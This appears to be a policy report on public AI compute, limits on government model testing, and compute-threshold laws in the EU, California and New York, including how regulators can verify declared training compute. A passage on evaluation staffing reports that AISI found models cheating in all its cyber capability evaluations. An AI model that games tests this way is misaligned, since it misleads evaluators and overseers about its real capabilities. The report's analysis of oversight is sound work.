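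Owning the hardware also doesn't make an agency more independent of its own government. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists raises a related problem with the classified tests, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for funding.

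### Which limit is tightest?

Access to models is the main limit on most public testing. An agency with black-box access for five days can't study a model's internal workings or fine-tune it, however many chips the agency has. Longer and deeper access would also help agencies make better use of the compute they already have, because staff could rerun faulty tests and look more closely at surprising results.

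Staff are the next limit, and could become the tighter one if developers gave evaluators more access. The worked example would produce 100,000 records of a model's attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic review of 6,390, many of them dozens of pages long. Somebody has to check such records, because a model may fail when a tool breaks or succeed by cheating. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Software can do much of the reading, but skilled people still have to decide what to look for. CAISI would pay most of its new scientists between $144,000 and $169,000, which is unlikely to attract many people from the leading AI companies.

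Compute is the tightest limit only for retraining and perhaps for the longest agent tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to a model's success rate on cyber tasks, so each further gain is more expensive than the last. If the token limit in the worked example rose from one million to ten million, a single evaluation on rented chips would cost about $2.2 million, or 15% of CAISI's current budget. A government could provide that compute with a modest grant or, if it owns a machine like El Capitan, about a day of the machine's time.

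## What does the gap mean for laws based on training compute?

The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. Regulators can enforce either threshold without a frontier-scale machine, by checking a developer's records. A more serious problem is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the state thresholds don't cover them. Meanwhile, at least ten public supercomputers could train a model above the EU's threshold.

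### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The model is then classed as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But a provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its compute suggests, and the Commission can put a model that used less compute in the same class.

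California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a "frontier model" must publish a short report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these larger developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

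New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

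| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Start date | enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute counted | all training, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | same as California |
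| Revenue test | none | over $500 million for the heaviest duties | same as California |
| Who can change the threshold | European Commission | state legislature | state legislature |

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's process is slower. The state's technology department recommends changes once a year, but only the legislature can make them. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

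The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell in advance that it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department invited public comments until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

The US has no federal threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical speed of more than 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Whether a cluster exceeded the speed limit could depend on definitions, because the order did not specify a precision. El Capitan's 8-bit peak of 8.7×10^19 FLOP/s is just under the limit, but the sparse figure that AMD advertises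 is well over it.

Congress could still set its own threshold. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California's technology department must follow a federal definition if doing so is consistent with SB 53's purpose.

### Which public machines could cross them

At 40% utilisation, the number of H100s needed to reach the EU threshold in 90 days is

10^25 / (9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 3,200

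and the American thresholds take ten times as many, or about 32,000. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, the chips would cost about $14 million for the smaller run and $140 million for the larger one.

| Machine | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 6.6 days | 66 days |
| Aurora | about 10 days | about 3 months |
| JUPITER Booster | 12 days | 4 months |
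| Frontier | 21 days | 7 months |
| Alps | 27 days | 9 months |
| Isambard-AI | 54 days | 18 months |

The other large public machines now running also need less than two months for 10^25 FLOP. Only El Capitan can pass 10^26 in 90 days, though Aurora comes close. If a laboratory got only the 21% utilisation that the Apertus project achieved on Alps, these times would nearly double. Even then, most of the machines could train a model above the EU threshold within 90 days.

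Further training for version 1.5 brought Apertus's total training compute to about 7.6×10^24 FLOP, not far below the EU threshold of 10^25. The Act counts cumulative compute, so three more rounds of the same size would take the model just past the threshold.

Reinforcement learning can push a model over the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations even when its pretraining is modest, so a regulator that counted only pretraining could miss some models above the threshold. Pretraining Reflection's model Beam took only a third of that amount. But Beam's total exceeds the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 11% of their 16-bit peak during its 7 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning.

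### Would the laws cover a public developer?

All three laws place duties on a model's developer and none on the computer's owner. When the British government gave a start-up 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI, for example, any legal duties for the resulting model would have fallen on the start-up. At 40% utilisation, that grant provided about 7×10^23 FLOP, far below any of the thresholds.

If a government laboratory trained the model itself, the EU law would be the most likely to apply. The AI Act counts public authorities and agencies as providers, and it covers providers outside the EU that put models on the EU market. A public laboratory that used JUPITER to train a model above 10^25 FLOP and then released it for general use would have the same duties as a company. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research. This exemption would cover many experiments on public machines,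 but probably not a national model meant for businesses.

New York's law doesn't cover governments because it applies to a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium set up under state law.

California's position is less clear because SB 53 uses "person" without defining it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that SB 53 also has no academic exemption. The University of California could therefore be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, and its revenue is far above $500 million. The question may become practical, since SB 53 also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would sit within the university if possible. The planning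 depends on funding from the legislature.

It is even harder to tell whether SB 53 covers Livermore. The federal government owns the laboratory, but a company, LLNS, operates it, and a company is normally a "person" in law. However, SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Most of its reporting duties also begin when a developer makes a model available to someone else, so a weapons model that never left Livermore's classified network would probably trigger few of them.

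A public laboratory could avoid the American laws altogether by starting from a company's open model. A laboratory is a frontier developer under either state's law only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Fine-tuning someone else's model takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Will the thresholds catch too many models?

The EU chose its training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when very few models had used that much. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't promised one.

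*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Epoch AI projected in 2025 that more than 200 models would be above 10^26 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from outside estimates of training compute. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that these estimates were too high for at least one leading developer, so the number of models above 10^26 may grow more slowly than predicted.

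The number of models above 10^25 FLOP will almost certainly be large, because many companies and universities can afford $14 million of computing. But the burden on developers would be modest by the standards of AI development. Testing 306 models at the $220,000 each worked out earlier would cost about $67 million, spread over several years and many developers. The greater risk is that the regulator's staff spend their time on unremarkable models and give too little attention to the few that matter.

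A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning estimated that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. However, applying it would require knowing the size of the largest run, which developers rarely publish. The largest run that Epoch AI has identified, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 5×10^25. The law would then have excluded any 2026 Claude model trained with less than that, however capable it was.

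### Will they miss capable models?

Anthropic's own figures are the best evidence that a threshold of 10^26 is too high. When the company released them, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a law relying on this threshold alone could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as one that the threshold had left outside regulation.

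SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold or to report incidents involving it. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, as outside observers suspect, it is a frontier developer. The law then protects its safety staff from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, whatever their size. In the law's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation.

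Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. If so, the lower threshold would newly cover some Anthropic models, while equally capable models from rivals were already above the old one. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though it would also cover many smaller competitors.

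Lowering the threshold would help for only a few years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the time it takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

and at sixfold a year it is 1.3 years. A model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would now need between 1.2×10^25 and 2.7×10^25.

The EU's supposedly outdated threshold is closer to the frontier than California's newer one. Raising the EU threshold to reduce the number of regulated models would probably exclude some of the most capable. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can train a dangerous model with less compute, but cheaper hardware is a reason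 to raise it, because more developers can reach the threshold with ordinary models.

The same problem affects proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for them. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He argued that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, training an equivalent model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

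Nesov's point holds for now, but the margin could disappear quickly. Another threefold improvement would reduce the requirement to about 3×10^25 FLOP, or roughly 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Half a dozen public machines already have more AI computing power than that. Inspectors would then have to watch university and government computing centres as well as companies' giant sites.

### Capability, spending or size

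The laws are ultimately about **capability**, and the EU Act already allows the Commission to judge it with benchmarks and other tools. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research. The cost of testing is no obstacle, but scores depend on how many tokens the evaluator lets the model use, so a law would have to fix that number or let a regulator update it. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, but they can't be sure how a model will score until they have trained it.

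Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, could give an earlier signal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, a State Senate bill, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones. The final law leaves these out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would apply to any organisation that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on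 a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 FLOP, close to the American thresholds. If chips' performance per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the same money will buy twice as much compute in less than three years. A spending threshold therefore exempts ordinary models that are cheap to train, but it is even worse than a fixed compute threshold at covering efficient models.

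Michigan's yearly total avoids part of this problem because it can include experiments and other research, which cost a leading developer far more than the final run. But it works badly for public machines because scientists usually receive their computing time free. A project could use El Capitan for two months and record almost no spending on compute.

**Developer size** is the easiest test to check, since companies already report their revenue. California uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, and raised the limit from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in the legislature. Combining a low compute threshold with a revenue test would cover most models from leading companies without imposing the full set of duties on universities and start-ups. This approach would miss a small company with an unusually capable model. Revenue also means little for a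 government laboratory, which is funded mainly by the public.

California may rely less on thresholds. In November 2026, recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* called for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would still need to decide which duties a small developer could reasonably carry out.

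On the evidence so far, the best arrangement is to use a low compute threshold to bring models to the regulator's attention, then use capability tests to set how strict the duties should be. The EU Act comes closest to this.

### What a regulator can check

California's SB 53 requires a developer's transparency report to include details such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. If a company releases a model without a report, the state can't tell from its own files whether the model was below the law's compute threshold or the company broke the law. The EU requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and its AI Office can ask to see it.

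A regulator can check a declared compute figure against the model's size and training data, and against the chip-hours used. For example, Apertus's size and training data imply 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Its main run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would yield 2.1×10^25 FLOP at the chips' full 16-bit speed. The implied utilisation is about 30%, which is normal for a large training run. If the team had declared 2×10^24 FLOP, the implied utilisation would have been under 10%, and the regulator would have had good reason to ask more questions.

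This check is weaker for reinforcement learning, where chips often run far below their peak speed and the rule of six operations per parameter per token doesn't apply. The inspector also needs to know the precision of the arithmetic, because the American laws count every operation equally. Seventy million H100-hours at 40% utilisation give 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic but 2×10^26 in 8-bit.

Chip-hours are harder to misstate if the company keeps detailed records of them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, time used, model and data. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI research, but the same logs would let a regulator add up the compute used for any one model.

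Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic version by using chips outside the logging system or labeling research as something else. They argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 could supply about 2.6 billion H100-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 3% of those hours. If the 6% error applies to the company's total, it would be large enough to hide two such runs. Threshold laws therefore need audits of individual training jobs, because company-wide totals are too coarse.

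Electricity use gives an independent upper limit. By the method used earlier for Colossus, 32,000 H100s need

32,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 50 megawatts

for the full 90 days. A company that has used much less electricity than that on H100s can't have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP on them. For a company with a gigawatt site the check is almost useless, since the run would be about 5% of its load. At 10^25 FLOP the requirement is only 5 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply without attracting attention. Newer chips lower both figures.

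Test results are a poor way to verify training compute, because a good score can come from better methods as easily as from more compute. But a model that scores far above others with the same declared compute deserves an audit, and may deserve closer oversight even if the declaration proves accurate.

All these checks depend on access to the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

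Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute among different uses. The company also promises to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That access would be enough to check a training log, but only at a company that volunteers it. A regulator would need the legal power to demand the same records from every developer, and could keep commercially sensitive details confidential.

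Inspectors could also look for undeclared training by comparing the released model with the last saved copy from the declared run. If the parameters differ, the model was trained further or modified in some other way. This comparison takes a few servers and access to both sets of parameters. Repeating the entire run to test whether the declared data and code produce the model is the only check that needs frontier-scale compute, and none of the three laws requires it.
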